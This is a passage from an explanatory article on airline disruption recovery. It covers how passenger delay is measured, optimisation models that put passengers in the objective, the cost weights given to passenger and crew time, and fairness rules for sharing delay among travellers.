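Disrupted passengers are few, but they lose a great deal of time. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Airline Operations* (2003) give these figures for August 2000:

| | Disrupted passengers | Other passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all passengers | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Average delay | 320 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Share of all passenger delay | 40% | 60% |

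Out of every thousand passengers, the 32 whose trips were disrupted lost about 10,200 minutes between them, and the other 968 lost about 15,500. Disrupted passengers also made up 80 per cent of those who arrived more than four hours late. A fifth of them had to wait overnight.

An average over operated flights does not show most of this. It excludes cancelled flights. When a passenger misses a connection, it records only the minutes by which the first flight was late, and it counts the second flight as zero delay if that flight left and landed on time. It also weights every flight equally, however many people are on board. In the MIT figures, the average passenger delay was 170 per cent of the average flight delay.

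Connecting passengers made up 35 per cent of all passengers but 60 per cent of disrupted ones. Their risk of disruption was 5.5 per cent, against 2 per cent for people on direct flights. About half of the disrupted connecting passengers had a cancelled flight, and the rest missed a connection. An optimiser that minimises flight delay gives connecting passengers no special protection, because a 40-minute delay counts the same whether it causes fifty missed connections or none.

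### The Passenger Delay Calculator

Airlines know when their flights land, but working out when each passenger arrived takes more effort. In *An Analysis of Airline Passenger Delays*, Bratu and Barnhart (2004) developed the Passenger Delay Calculator to do this, using bookings and flight records from a major US airline. They concluded that the usual flight-based measures underestimate passengers' delays.

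Their version covered a single airline. Barnhart, Fearing and Vaze (2014), in *Modeling Passenger Travel and Delays in the National Air Transportation System*, extended it to 20. It reconstructs each passenger's journey as follows:

1. The program first identifies the disrupted passengers. These are people with a cancelled or diverted flight, and people whose first flight came in so late that they had less than 15 minutes to change planes.
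2. For everyone else, the delay is simply how late their last flight landed. A late first flight makes no difference if they still caught the second, and an early arrival counts as zero.
3. The program puts the disrupted passengers in a queue, ordered by when their trip broke down. For a cancellation, that is the planned departure time. For a missed connection, it is the time at which the late flight landed.
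4. It takes each passenger in turn and looks for the trip with the earliest scheduled arrival that has a free seat and leaves at least 45 minutes after the disruption. It tries the original airline and its partners first, then all the others.
5. It calculates the delay from the time at which the new trip actually arrived. If the new trip also fails, the passenger goes through the search again.
6. It limits the delay from rebooking to 8 hours for disruptions between 5 am and 5 pm, and to 16 hours for those at night. Anyone who cannot get a seat within the limit receives the limit as their delay.

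Suppose a passenger has 50 minutes to change planes and the first flight lands 40 minutes late. Only 10 minutes remain, so the Calculator treats the connection as missed. If the next trip with a free seat arrives four hours after the original one, the passenger's delay is four hours. Flight statistics would show one flight that was 40 minutes late and perhaps another that was on time.

The last step matters a good deal because about a fifth of disrupted passengers were assigned the limit instead of a calculated delay. The average delay of a disrupted passenger was 376 minutes with limits of 6 and 12 hours, and 672 minutes with a limit of 24 hours throughout. Barnhart and colleagues chose cautious limits, but the exact average still depends partly on that choice. The share of passengers disrupted, 3.3 per cent, was the same under every limit.

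With the 8- and 16-hour limits, they estimated that the average passenger on a US domestic trip in 2007 arrived 30 minutes late, about twice the average flight delay of 15 minutes. Disrupted passengers lost 449 minutes each and accounted for nearly half of all passenger delay. The August 2000 pattern came from one month of bookings at one airline, so finding a similar pattern across 20 airlines over a whole year is reassuring, although both results depend on much the same method. Researchers have since used the Calculator to assess the US limit on tarmac waits.

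The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between airlines. In 2007, JetBlue's flights were 20 minutes late on average, and those of Pinnacle, a regional airline, were 14 minutes late. But Pinnacle's passengers arrived 41 minutes late on average, compared with 34 minutes for JetBlue's. Regional airlines as a group cancelled more of their flights than low-cost airlines such as JetBlue (3.4 per cent compared with 1.2 per cent), and more of their passengers had to make connections.

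The harm from a cancellation depends heavily on what other flights are available. Disrupted passengers on direct trips lost an average of 304 minutes on routes where an airline had at least ten flights a day, and 512 minutes on routes with three or fewer. Disrupted passengers due to leave in the afternoon or evening lost 533 minutes, compared with 320 for those due to leave in the morning, though the higher limit at night accounts for part of that gap. An objective with one fixed penalty per cancellation cannot reflect any of these differences.

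### Two models that put passengers in the objective

Bratu and Barnhart also investigated how better recovery decisions would affect passengers. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe two models, both of which assign each flight a departure time or cancel it. One minimises the number of disrupted passengers, and the other minimises total passenger delay.

In the first model, let *x* equal 1 if flight *f* leaves at time *t*. The other letters have the same meaning as before. The model minimises

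$$\sum_p n_p\, z_p$$

subject to three main conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_t x_{f,t} + y_f &= 1 \\
z_p &\ge y_f \\
z_p &\ge x_{f,t} + \sum_{u \in E(t)} x_{g,u} - 1
\end{aligned}
$$

The first condition gives every flight exactly one departure time or cancels it. The second marks an itinerary as broken if the airline cancels any flight in it. The third covers connections from flight *f* to flight *g*, where *E*(*t*) is the set of departure times for *g* that are too early for someone who left on *f* at time *t*. If the plan has *f* leave at *t* and *g* leave at a time in *E*(*t*), the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the itinerary counts as broken. Otherwise the right-hand side is zero or less, and the condition has no effect.

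Further constraints ensure that each flight has an aircraft of the right type and that enough aircraft finish the day at each airport. The model excludes departure times that would take a crew past its maximum working day. Users can also add constraints that preserve a crew's planned sequence of flights. Each of these constraints has a shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve if the airline loosened the constraint by one unit. Here the shadow price indicates how much passengers would gain if, for example, a reserve crew took over a flight.

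The number of possible departure times is a problem, as in most recovery models. One option per minute would mean 10,000 to 20,000 options for a day's flights. The MIT method includes only times that could improve the plan, such as the moment when an aircraft becomes ready or a departure just late enough to save a connection. This cuts the number of options by a factor of five to ten. According to the notes, the model then runs fast enough for a control centre, though they do not give a running time.

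The second model has to work out where everyone goes. Let *q* be the number of passengers booked on itinerary *p* who end up travelling on itinerary *r*, and let *b* be the delay this causes each of them. The model minimises

$$\sum_p \sum_r b_{p,r}\, q_{p,r}$$

The model required every passenger to have an itinerary and every flight to carry no more people than it had seats. It had about 500,000 integer variables and took 12 hours to solve, which is too slow for a controller to use. The approximation used instead keeps the structure of the first model but assigns each disrupted passenger an expected delay, estimated with the Passenger Delay Calculator, and adds the delays of everyone else.

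The two objectives can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a flight with 150 people on board could wait 50 minutes for five more, who would otherwise arrive 320 minutes late. Waiting makes all 155 people 50 minutes late, a total of 7,750 minutes. Leaving on time delays only the five, for a total of 1,600 minutes. The first model would hold the flight, as long as the delay broke no other connections, while the second would have it leave on time.

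In simulations, the MIT models reduced the number of disrupted passengers by 10 to 20 per cent on bad days. Bratu and Barnhart's *Flight operations recovery* (2006) combines the airline's operating costs with the estimated cost of passengers' delays and disruptions in one objective. Its simulations of several days, using data from a major US airline, suggest that such models could noticeably reduce passengers' delays without raising operating costs. This is encouraging, but the developers ran the tests in their own simulator, and several days is a small sample.

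### Cancelling more flights to strand fewer people

According to the MIT notes, a cancellation can sometimes help passengers overall. This is most likely when the cancelled flight is nearly empty, its delay would be severe and many people further along the aircraft's route would miss connections. The benefit also depends on finding seats for the people on the cancelled flight, and an optimiser that plans passengers last chooses cancellations before checking whether those seats exist.

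Maher, in *A novel passenger recovery approach for the integrated airline recovery problem*, makes rebooking part of the decision to cancel. Instead of one variable for each cancellation, the model has many, each with a different plan for moving the passengers to later flights. If a flight has *N* passengers, the cost of cancelling it is

$$K = sN + \sum_j h_j\,(r_j - s)$$

Here *s* is the cost of stranding one passenger, *h* is the number of people the airline moves to flight *j*, and *r* is the cost of moving each of them. Suppose a flight has 60 passengers, stranding each one costs 200 euros, and moving one costs 30. Cancelling the flight costs 12,000 euros if there are no free seats and 3,500 if there are 50. The optimiser can also delay a later flight so that people from the cancelled one can catch it.

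Maher tested this on a one-day schedule with 262 flights, 28,492 passengers, 48 aircraft and 79 crews. In each of 16 scenarios, one of the two busiest airports closed for three or five hours. The comparison model planned aircraft and crews together but ignored rebooking. A simple routine then moved passengers to the next available flight.

Including rebooking in the model reduced the airline's recovery costs by 23 per cent on average. The biggest saving, 43 per cent, came in a scenario where the new model cancelled ten flights and the old one cancelled five. The new model left 27 passengers without a new flight, compared with 380 under the old one, so judging the plans by cancellations alone would have favoured the one that stranded more people.

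Across all scenarios, the number of people with a delayed or cancelled flight fell from 4,988 to 4,376 on average. But the average delay per passenger hardly changed, so the main benefit went to people who would otherwise have had no flight. The cost fell partly because the airline keeps the fares of passengers it rebooks, which it would lose if it stranded them. The method assumes that people take a single direct flight, as many customers of low-cost airlines do, so it doesn't address missed connections.

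### Passengers who refuse the new flight

All the models so far assume that passengers take whatever seat the airline offers them. Some will take a refund and fly with a competitor, or give up on the trip. If an airline delays a flight to collect 60 people from a cancelled one and 25 of them have already left, it has kept everyone else on board waiting for only 35 people.

Cadarso and Vaze (2023), in *Passenger-Centric Integrated Airline Schedule and Aircraft Recovery*, include a model of passengers' reactions in the optimiser that chooses the schedule, aircraft and new itineraries. Delaying or cancelling a flight changes what compensation passengers can claim and how attractive their alternatives are, which affects how many accept the new booking. These reactions make passenger costs non-linear, so the method first converts the costs into an exactly equivalent linear form that a standard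 solver can handle.

Cadarso and Vaze tested the method on data from two major European airlines, with delayed flights, closed airports and grounded aircraft. It produced better plans than the airlines' actual decisions, and the plans still performed well when passengers reacted differently from the forecast. The university news article *Dartmouth Engineering Helps Airlines Better Understand and Serve Passenger Needs* (Mayor, 2022) quotes Vaze as saying that such plans can save airlines more than 400,000 dollars a day and reduce no-shows by up to 70 per cent. Both figures come from simulations.

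The savings go to the airline. Passengers gain when the airline offers them a better flight to keep their business, or when it stops holding seats that nobody will use. But a passenger who switches to a competitor may drop out of the airline's delay figures, much like the passengers without a seat in Lin and colleagues' model. To count that passenger's loss, the airline would need an estimate of when they arrived, or at least a default such as the Calculator's 8 or 16 hours.

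### Too slow, or too little data?

Airlines have practical reasons to keep counting flights. Passenger-level models take longer to solve and need to know who is going where.

The objection about speed was decisive against a model that took 12 hours, but it is weaker now. Lin and colleagues solved cases with 372 flights and 27,189 passengers in under ten minutes on a laptop, accepting any plan within 5 per cent of the best possible cost. They grouped passengers by itinerary, which left 752 groups, so the difficulty depends more on the number of different itineraries than on the number of passengers.

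Ten minutes is longer than the few minutes the KLM team allows its controllers, and this model leaves out crews. Maher's model includes crews but took up to 20 minutes in most scenarios and longer in the rest. None of these methods handles crews, connections and individual passengers within a few minutes. An airline that cannot wait could still minimise the number of disrupted passengers, which requires only the number of people booked on each itinerary. That would ignore how long each passenger waits, but would distinguish a delay that breaks fifty connections from one that breaks none.

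The lack of data is mainly a problem for outsiders, since an airline has its own bookings. Public US statistics give monthly or quarterly passenger totals by route, but they don't show how many people planned to connect from one particular flight to another. Barnhart and colleagues filled this gap by generating about 273 million possible itineraries and estimating how many people took each one. Their estimates depended on the day and time of departure, the length of the connection, the size of the aircraft and whether the airline had cancelled a flight.

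Barnhart and colleagues checked the method against one quarter's real bookings from a large airline and found that it overestimated total passenger delay by 2.7 per cent. The test was rather favourable, because the model of passengers' habits was built from the same bookings, but the error is small enough to make outside estimates useful. They suspect the method overestimated because airlines already do slightly more for passengers than it can detect, perhaps by shifting delays to emptier flights.

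Airlines' own records also have gaps. They may not include an onward flight that a passenger booked separately with another airline, and they cannot show in advance who will refuse a new seat. Cadarso and Vaze found that even a very approximate model of passengers' reactions was significantly better for the airline than ignoring those reactions, so an airline would not need complete data to start modelling them.

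## The weight given to an hour of someone's time

An airline that counts hours instead of flights still has to decide what an hour is worth. It needs a weight in euros for passengers' time and, if it wants to count more than overtime pay, another for crews' time. Together, these weights determine how much crew time the optimiser will use to save passengers an hour.

### Two weights make an exchange rate

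Let *M* be the airline's cost in euros, *H* the hours by which passengers arrive late, and *W* the extra hours that crews work. The airline puts a weight *p* on each passenger-hour and *c* on each extra crew-hour. Overtime pay is already in *M*, so *c* covers only what the extra hours cost the crew beyond that pay. The objective is:

$$Z = M + pH + cW$$

In the invented example, the cancel plan costs 6,000 euros and 480 passenger-hours. The delay plan costs 12,000 euros, 240 passenger-hours and 30 crew-hours.

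$$
\begin{aligned}
Z_{\text{cancel}} &= 6{,}000 + 480p \\
Z_{\text{delay}} &= 12{,}000 + 240p + 30c
\end{aligned}
$$

The optimiser chooses the delay plan when its total is lower. Subtracting 6,000 and 240*p* from both totals gives 6,000 + 30*c* < 240*p*, and dividing by 240 gives:

$$p > 25 + \frac{c}{8}$$

If *c* is zero, the plans tie when *p* is 25 euros, as before. If *p* is 40 euros, the delay plan has the lower total until *c* reaches 120 euros, when both totals are 25,200 euros. The table shows the crew weight at which the plans tie for each of several passenger weights.

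| Passenger weight *p* | Crew weight *c* at the tie | Passenger-hours that one crew-hour counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 25 euros | 0 euros | 0 |
| 30 euros | 40 euros | 1.3 |
| 40 euros | 120 euros | 3 |
| 100 euros | 600 euros | 6 |
| 1,000 euros | 7,800 euros | 7.8 |

The last column is the exchange rate between the two groups' time. If one manager sets *p* at 40 and another sets *c* at 120, the optimiser will treat an hour of a pilot's time as worth three hours of a passenger's, even if neither manager ever compared the two.

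The rate in the table never reaches 8, because the delay plan saves eight passenger-hours for every crew-hour it uses. If the airline counts a crew-hour as eight passenger-hours or more, it will cancel the flight however highly it values passengers' time. On another day that ratio will be different, and the same weights may favour the passengers.

Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking of plans, so doubling *p*, *c* and the weight on money leaves the ranking unchanged. An airline that announced a "passenger weight of 40" would reveal very little unless it also published the other weights.

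### Where the numbers come from

To value an hour of delay, an airline can start from its own accounts. The University of Westminster's *The cost of passenger delay to airlines in Europe* (2015) distinguishes three kinds of cost. Hard costs are money the airline pays because of a delay, such as for rebooking or meals. Soft costs are future revenue it expects to lose because unhappy passengers go elsewhere. "Internalised" costs, such as a lost business deal or a missed social event, fall on the passenger.

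If the weights cover only hard and soft costs, the optimiser chooses plans that save the airline money. To include internalised costs, the airline needs an estimate of how much passengers value their time, and public bodies publish several.

Developers can also choose a weight for its effect on the plans. Arıkan, Gürel and Aktürk (2017), in *Flight Network-Based Approach for Integrated Airline Recovery with Cruise Speed Control*, describe a 2016 model by Maher that raises the cost of cancelling a flight to reduce passengers' dissatisfaction. The higher figure makes cancellations rarer, which ought to help passengers, but it doesn't measure anything in particular.

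A developer might adjust such a weight until controllers stop rejecting the plans. This is useful in practice because controllers know things that the formula leaves out, but it also builds their existing preferences into the optimiser. If they have always favoured long-haul flights over short ones, a well-tuned optimiser will do so too, and the weight responsible may be labelled only "cancellation cost".

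### What late passengers cost a European airline

The Westminster estimates are the standard reference in Europe. The table gives the 2015 base figures, in 2014 euros, for an Airbus A320, a common short-haul aircraft. The last column assumes an illustrative 150 people on board.

| Flight delay | Passenger cost to the airline | Soft cost within it | Cost per passenger-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 310 | 19 | 8 |
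| 1 hour | 4,030 | 590 | 27 |
| 2 hours | 13,500 | 1,620 | 45 |
| 3 hours | 26,940 | 2,460 | 60 |
| 5 hours | 65,020 | 4,110 | 87 |

Cook and Tanner (2015), in *European airline delay cost reference values*, put the cost of a one-hour wait at the gate for an A320 at 4,590 euros, excluding knock-on delays to later flights. Passengers account for 4,030 euros of this, or 88 per cent, and the remaining 560 euros cover everything else, including crew, maintenance and fuel. Knock-on delays raise the total to 8,350 euros. An optimiser that already calculates those delays should use the smaller figure to avoid counting them twice.

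The figures look more precise than they are. For the 2015 edition, the researchers tried to estimate hard costs from airlines' legal duties. They put the cost per short-haul passenger at about 5 euros after two hours, 32 after three and 108 after five. The 5 euros are for refreshments costing 6 euros, which they assumed four in five passengers would take. Most of the increase at three hours is statutory compensation, which they assumed only 11 per cent of entitled passengers would claim. A passenger who doesn't claim therefore costs the airline much less than one who does, even if both wait equally long.

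The researchers compared this method with their 2010 figures. The new hard costs were on average 78 per cent of the old ones for a 15-minute delay, but only 26 per cent for a five-hour delay. For an A320 delayed by five hours, they were 20 per cent, a fivefold difference. Recovery decisions matter most for such long delays. The new costs may be lower partly because the older method tried to include costs beyond airlines' legal duties. The researchers kept the 2010 costs, raised them by 8.8 per cent for inflation and updated the number of passengers per aircraft.

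A consultation did little to settle the question. The university sent the estimates to more than 400 airlines and other airspace users but received few replies. One major European airline's own figures for a one-hour delay were within 5 per cent of the estimates for narrow-body aircraft and 20 per cent for wide-bodies. This is encouraging, but it covers only a fairly short delay. Cook and Tanner call the state of the art "immature".

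The soft costs are weaker still. The researchers distribute them along an S-shaped curve of passengers' dissatisfaction, which stays low for short delays, climbs steeply as they lengthen and then levels off. The consultation document calls soft costs "often a dominant component" of the economics of unpunctuality. Yet they make up only 15 per cent of the A320's passenger cost for a one-hour delay and 6 per cent for a five-hour delay.

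One reason may be that the researchers scale soft costs down when they total them across many flights, because a customer who leaves one airline usually moves to another. That makes sense for a study of the whole industry, but an individual airline loses all of that customer's future business, so a weight copied from the table may be too low even for an airline that cares only about profit.

Cook (2023), in *European performance assessment*, lists a further edition from 2021, made for the BEACON research project. He also warns that fuel is no longer cheap and inflation is no longer very low, that passengers claim compensation much more often, and that soft costs still need research. But the 2015 values are still in use. IATA's *Air traffic control delays in Europe* (2026) adjusts them to 2025 prices, so its passenger costs are essentially the 2010 costs updated for inflation and fuller aircraft.

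Airlines have used the figures too. According to the University of Westminster's *Delay cost management in European aviation*, one airline combined them with its own data to show pilots what they could save by changing their everyday flight planning.

### What an hour is worth to the passenger

Official values of time estimate what an hour is worth to a passenger. EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, defines this value in *Passenger value of time* as what passengers would pay to save time on a journey, or accept as compensation for losing it. It lists several estimates, shown in the table in euros per hour at 2022 prices. The last column applies each leisure value to the invented example, with no crew weight.

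| Source of the estimate | Leisure | Business | Plan chosen if everyone is travelling for leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Airports Commission | 8.60 | 63.80 | Cancel |
| European Commission study | 20.47 | 49.98 | Cancel |
| French ecology ministry | 59.80 | 83.50 | Delay |

On these figures, an hour of a French holidaymaker's time is worth seven times an hour of a British holidaymaker's. Some of that gap must come from the methods used, since the French values come from guidance on average long-distance travel and the British values from a study of airport delays. An airline could defend either value as official, and its choice would determine whether 60 people fly that day.

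The airline's choice also depends on the mix of passengers. With the European Commission values and the same mix on both flights, the average value of an hour reaches 25 euros when about 15 per cent of passengers are travelling on business. The airline cancels the flight below that share and delays both flights above it.

These values are hourly averages, and none was designed for severe disruption. EUROCONTROL cautions that the true value rises with the length of the delay, so using the averages for someone eight hours late is likely to understate the loss.

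Whether an hour of delay costs the airline less than the official value of a passenger's time depends on the length of the delay, because the airline's hourly cost rises with longer delays and the official values do not. In the A320 example, a one-hour delay costs the airline 27 euros per passenger, which is between the leisure and business values in the European Commission study. A five-hour delay costs it 87 euros per passenger per hour, more than any value in the table.

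In the United States, the passengers' time on a flight tends to be valued at more than the cost of running the aircraft. Airlines for America put US airlines' average operating cost at about 101 dollars per minute in 2024, counting time in the air and taxiing. IATA cites an FAA value of 63.95 dollars for an hour of a passenger's time. At that rate, the time of 150 passengers is worth about 160 dollars a minute.

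Adding a value of time to hard costs creates a different problem, double counting. Suppose a passenger loses time worth 100 euros and the airline pays 100 euros in compensation. Together they are 100 euros worse off, but the formula counts 200. The 2009 competition objective does this because it includes both compensation and inconvenience. An airline may accept that because it does bear the payment, but it then gives more weight to passengers who have a legal claim than to those who have lost as much and have none.

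### Cabin, fare and loyalty

An official value for business travel already gives some people's hours more weight than others'. The competition formula does the same by setting different rates for different cabins and kinds of trip. Bisaillon and colleagues explain that the formula uses the highest cabin booked on any part of the trip, so someone with a business seat on one flight and an economy seat on the next counts as a business passenger for the whole delay.

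Sinclair, Cordeau and Laporte (2015), in *A Column Generation Post-Optimization Heuristic*, write out each term of the same objective. A passenger's cabin affects the term for inconvenience, but not the airline's spending on meals and hotels. The higher weight for premium passengers is therefore a judgement that they suffer more from the same delay, in addition to any difference in what the airline must refund.

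Such differences can reverse a decision. In the invented example, let *a* be the hourly weight for the 60 passengers whose flight the airline might cancel, and *b* the weight for the 180 on the other flight. With no crew weight, the delay plan wins when:

$$420a > 6{,}000 + 180b$$

Suppose the 60 are travelling for leisure at 20.47 euros an hour and the 180 on business at 49.98. The left side is about 8,600 and the right side about 15,000, so the airline cancels. If the 60 are travelling on business and the 180 for leisure, the left side is about 21,000 and the right side 9,700, so both flights operate. The number of people and the hours they would lose are the same in both cases.

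Status can also affect passengers after the airline has set its revised schedule. If the airline fills the last available seats in order of fare or loyalty tier, someone with an expensive ticket and flexible plans may leave tonight while someone with a cheap ticket misses surgery.

The best argument for giving some passengers priority is that they paid for it. A flexible business fare covers more than a comfortable seat, and a traveller who chose the cheapest ticket may have knowingly accepted worse service when things go wrong. The Westminster document cites a 2009 study by Bhadra in which travellers appeared to trade their right to complain for lower fares. Frequent flyers also face delays more often. In Lubbe and Victor's research on corporate travellers, which the same document summarises, frequent flyers made up 24 per cent of the group but experienced 64 per cent of the substantial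 delays.

Airlines have a commercial reason too. Ferrer and colleagues studied 348,468 passengers of a major international airline over 29 months. According to the University of Westminster, loyalty members took 0.58 fewer trips on average after one delay of more than an hour, and non-members took 0.17 fewer. Losing a member's goodwill therefore costs the airline more. But the relative effect was the same in both groups. Members cut more trips because they took more to begin with, so the study is not evidence that they minded the delay more.

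Business passengers' higher fares only partly justify giving their time more weight, because passengers rarely know what priority they are buying. An airline may advertise a shorter check-in queue, but it is unlikely to publish how many hours of delay in economy its optimiser treats as equal to one hour in business. An employer may also have paid for the business seat, rather than the person sitting in it.

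Willingness to pay also depends on income. Suppose two people would miss the same funeral, and one would pay 400 euros to arrive on time while the other could afford only 50. A weight based on willingness to pay treats the first person's loss as eight times as great. A single value for everyone, such as the FAA's all-purpose figure, avoids this, but it also treats a missed funeral the same as a late start to a beach holiday.

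Fare is a poor guide to need. The Westminster document cites a survey in which almost 29 per cent of passengers on Ryanair, a low-cost airline, were travelling on business. Lesgourgues and Malavolti (2023), in *Social cost of airline delays*, find that delays cost passengers more on the outward journey, before a short stay, and at certain times of day. An airline can often see all three in its bookings. Their method draws on airlines' pricing data, so income still has some influence on the results, but an airline could use it to distinguish someone going away for one night from someone going for two weeks. The remaining option is to ask passengers how urgent their trip is, which would work only if they had some reason not to exaggerate.

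### Fuel against missed connections

Airlines have long used a single number, the cost index, to trade time against fuel. It is the amount of extra fuel worth burning to save one unit of time, which Airbus expresses in kilograms per minute. Pilots fly faster when the index is higher. Marla, Vaaben and Barnhart (2011), in *Integrated Disruption Management and Flight Planning*, studied a major European airline that normally used an index of 30 and let its pilots go up to 300 when they were late.

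One study calculated what it would cost to fly a long-haul flight at different speeds after it left an hour late. The passenger costs, in dollars, are those borne by the airline, including lost goodwill.

| Cost index | Flight time | Fuel | Passenger cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 454 minutes | 53,776 | 103,337 | 157,113 |
| 300 | 442 minutes | 55,962 | 102,010 | 157,972 |
| 500 | 431 minutes | 58,401 | 42,715 | 101,116 |
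| 1,100 | 424 minutes | 61,651 | 38,362 | 100,013 |

Speeding up to an index of 300, the airline's limit, raised the total cost slightly because it burned 2,186 dollars of fuel to save 1,327 dollars of passenger cost. Saving another 11 minutes cut the passenger cost by more than half, since many people could then make their connections. A fixed index can't account for this because the value of a minute depends on who is on board and where they are going next.

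Marla and colleagues let a recovery optimiser change flight speeds, as well as swap aircraft, cancel flights and hold connecting flights for up to 15 minutes. They estimated that this would reduce the number of disrupted passengers by 66 to 83 per cent and the airline's total costs by 5.7 to 5.9 per cent, while using about 0.15 per cent more fuel.

The optimiser uses the airline's own estimate of 1.09 dollars for each minute a passenger is late, and 457.80 dollars for each disrupted passenger. At the assumed fuel price, it would burn about a kilogram of fuel to save one passenger one minute, and about 430 kilograms to save one passenger's connection. Cancelling a flight adds 20,000 dollars, about as much as disrupting 44 passengers, before any costs for the people on board are included.

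This objective has no term for people harmed by the extra emissions, beyond whatever taxes the fuel price includes. Cook and Tanner's 2015 reference values also leave out the cost of carbon, on the grounds that it was much smaller than the normal swings in fuel prices. Their earlier paper, *The challenge of managing airline delay costs* (2009), did add possible future emissions charges to the trade-off between fuel and delay.

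The 66 to 83 per cent figure needs some caution because the baseline gave disrupted passengers a weight of zero and kept flight speeds fixed. Some of the improvement must come from giving those passengers any weight at all, which requires no extra fuel. In a test with one flight 20 minutes late, the optimiser held connecting flights for up to 15 minutes and avoided nearly all the disruptions without burning more fuel. When the flight was an hour late, it avoided about 70 per cent of them but used 6 to 9 per cent more fuel per long-haul flight. The data were also pieced together from flight delays in June and July 2008 and two weeks of bookings that November.

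The result is still good news for passengers. The objective contains only the airline's costs, but missed connections are expensive enough for this airline that it would gain by preventing most of them, even if it didn't value passengers' time for its own sake.

Arıkan and colleagues extend the approach to crews and let the optimiser choose any speed within a range, whereas Marla and colleagues' model picks from a list. Arıkan and colleagues' model can also follow individual passengers through the network, which they say measures the cost of delay more realistically. Marla and colleagues had to approximate this cost because their detailed model still gave expensive plans after five minutes. However, the newer model's accounting for crews is cruder, because it has difficulty handling rules that depend on the order and timing of a crew's flights, such as some rest requirements.

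### Does the eighth hour cost more than the first?

A constant weight treats every hour alike. If later hours are worse, the cost should rise faster than the delay. Let *f*(*h*) be the cost of making one passenger *h* hours late. With no crew weight, the delay plan in the invented example wins when:

$$60f(8) - 240f(1) > 6{,}000$$

Dividing by 60 gives *f*(8) − 4*f*(1) > 100. With a constant weight, this becomes 8*p* − 4*p* > 100, or *p* > 25 as before. The table compares a constant 20 euros an hour with a cost of 2*h*² euros for a delay of *h* hours.

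| | Constant: 20*h* | Rising: 2*h*² |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger, 1 hour late | 20 euros | 2 euros |
| One passenger, 8 hours late | 160 euros | 128 euros |
| Cancel plan, total | 15,600 euros | 13,680 euros |
| Delay plan, total | 16,800 euros | 12,480 euros |
| Plan chosen | Cancel | Delay |

The rising formula assigns a lower cost to both delays, but the optimiser still keeps the flight. Its choice depends on how much worse eight hours are than one, and the rising formula makes them 64 times as bad. An optimiser with rising costs will tend to spread a delay over many people, while one with a constant weight will accept a few very long waits if that lowers the total cost.

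The competition formula uses a constant rate for each passenger. Marla and colleagues' formula sets a separate cost for each itinerary, partly so that long delays can count disproportionately more. But their figure of 457.80 dollars is exactly 420 minutes at 1.09 dollars a minute, so in their tests the seventh hour of delay costs the same as the first.

The cost of each extra minute of delay may rise for two reasons. A longer wait can be worse for the person, who may lose a night's sleep or miss an event. A longer flight delay also makes more passengers miss connections, so the cost per minute can rise even if every passenger values every hour equally. An airline should keep the two reasons separate, because an optimiser that already counts missed connections will count some of them again if it also uses a curve based on flight delays, such as Westminster's.

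The cost of each extra hour may not keep rising. In the Westminster figures for an A320, the second hour adds 1,030 euros of soft cost, but each of the next three adds only 820 to 840. By then, many of the passengers the airline will lose because of the delay have presumably made up their minds. Similarly, someone whose meeting ended at noon may not care much whether they land at three or at five.

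The Westminster tables cap delays at five hours, partly because flight delays that long are rare. But passengers often wait longer. In the US data for 2007, the average disrupted passenger arrived about seven and a half hours late. If an airline applied the cap to individual passengers, its optimiser would give no weight to getting someone home after six hours instead of twelve.

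## Who bears the delay: totals, fairness and competing airlines

If every passenger-hour of delay has the same weight, a plan's score depends only on the total delay. Moving five hours of delay from one passenger to another leaves the score unchanged, even if the second passenger is already ten hours late. Weights that differ by cabin or loyalty tier change how much each person's delay counts, but the formula still adds up the weighted delays, so a large enough reduction in delay for some passengers can justify any increase for others.

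A formula that does not account for who is delayed has the advantage that it cannot favour particular people, such as the chief executive's relatives. But it also does not account for how unevenly the harm is spread. An airline that cares about this unevenness needs a different rule for combining people's losses.

### Four ways to combine people's delays

Let $h_i$ be the number of hours by which passenger *i* arrives late. The sum rule minimises the total of all the $h_i$, and the worst-off rule minimises the largest. In the invented example, both rules favour the delay plan because its total delay is 240 hours against 480, and its longest delay is 1 hour against 8.

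The two rules disagree if the smaller flight has 20 passengers instead of 60:

| | Cancel plan | Delay plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers arriving late | 20 | 200 | Cancel |
| Total delay | 20 × 8 = 160 hours | 200 × 1 = 200 hours | Cancel |
| Longest delay | 8 hours | 1 hour | Delay |
| Sum of squared delays | 20 × 64 = 1,280 | 200 × 1 = 200 | Delay |

If the airline's own costs stay the same, cancelling is 6,000 euros cheaper and also causes fewer hours of delay, so the optimiser would cancel the flight however much weight it gave passengers.

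There is a good argument for using the sum. If the 200 passengers did not yet know which flight they would be on, each would have a one in ten chance of losing eight hours under the cancel plan, an average of 0.8 hours, but would certainly lose an hour under the delay plan. Anyone who minds every hour equally would choose the cancel plan, and over many disruptions would lose less time by it. However, this holds only if everyone shares the risk. People who live near a small airport are usually on the small flight, so they would face cancellation more often.

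The worst-off rule protects the person with the longest delay, even if this means an absurd amount of delay for everyone else. It would make 10,000 people an hour late to spare one person a two-hour delay. It also doesn't help the airline choose between plans when the longest delay is unavoidable. If one passenger will be stuck overnight whatever the airline does, the rule treats all plans as equally good as long as nobody is delayed longer than that passenger.

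A lexicographic rule, which applies priorities in strict order, solves the second problem. It compares plans by their longest delay, then by their second longest if those are equal, and so on. An airline can also rank goals this way. For example, if it first minimises the number of people stranded overnight and uses cost only to break ties, it will accept any extra cost to avoid stranding one more passenger.

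Between the sum and the worst-off rule lies a family of functions known as α-fairness. For delays, one version minimises

$$\sum_i h_i^{\,1+\alpha}$$

This is the sum when α is 0 and the sum of squares when α is 1, which has the same shape as the rising cost of 2*h*² in the earlier example. As α grows, the longest delays dominate and the result approaches the worst-off rule. With 20 people on the smaller flight, the cancel plan scores 20 × 8^(1+α) and the delay plan scores 200 whatever α is. They tie when α is about 0.11, so on hours alone, an α only slightly above 0 is enough to favour keeping the flight.

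For benefits, such as seats or completed trips, the usual version maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

where $u_i$ is what party *i* receives. At α = 1 this formula would divide by zero, so the sum of log $u_i$ takes its place. That case is called proportional fairness. Under it, no change could produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses.

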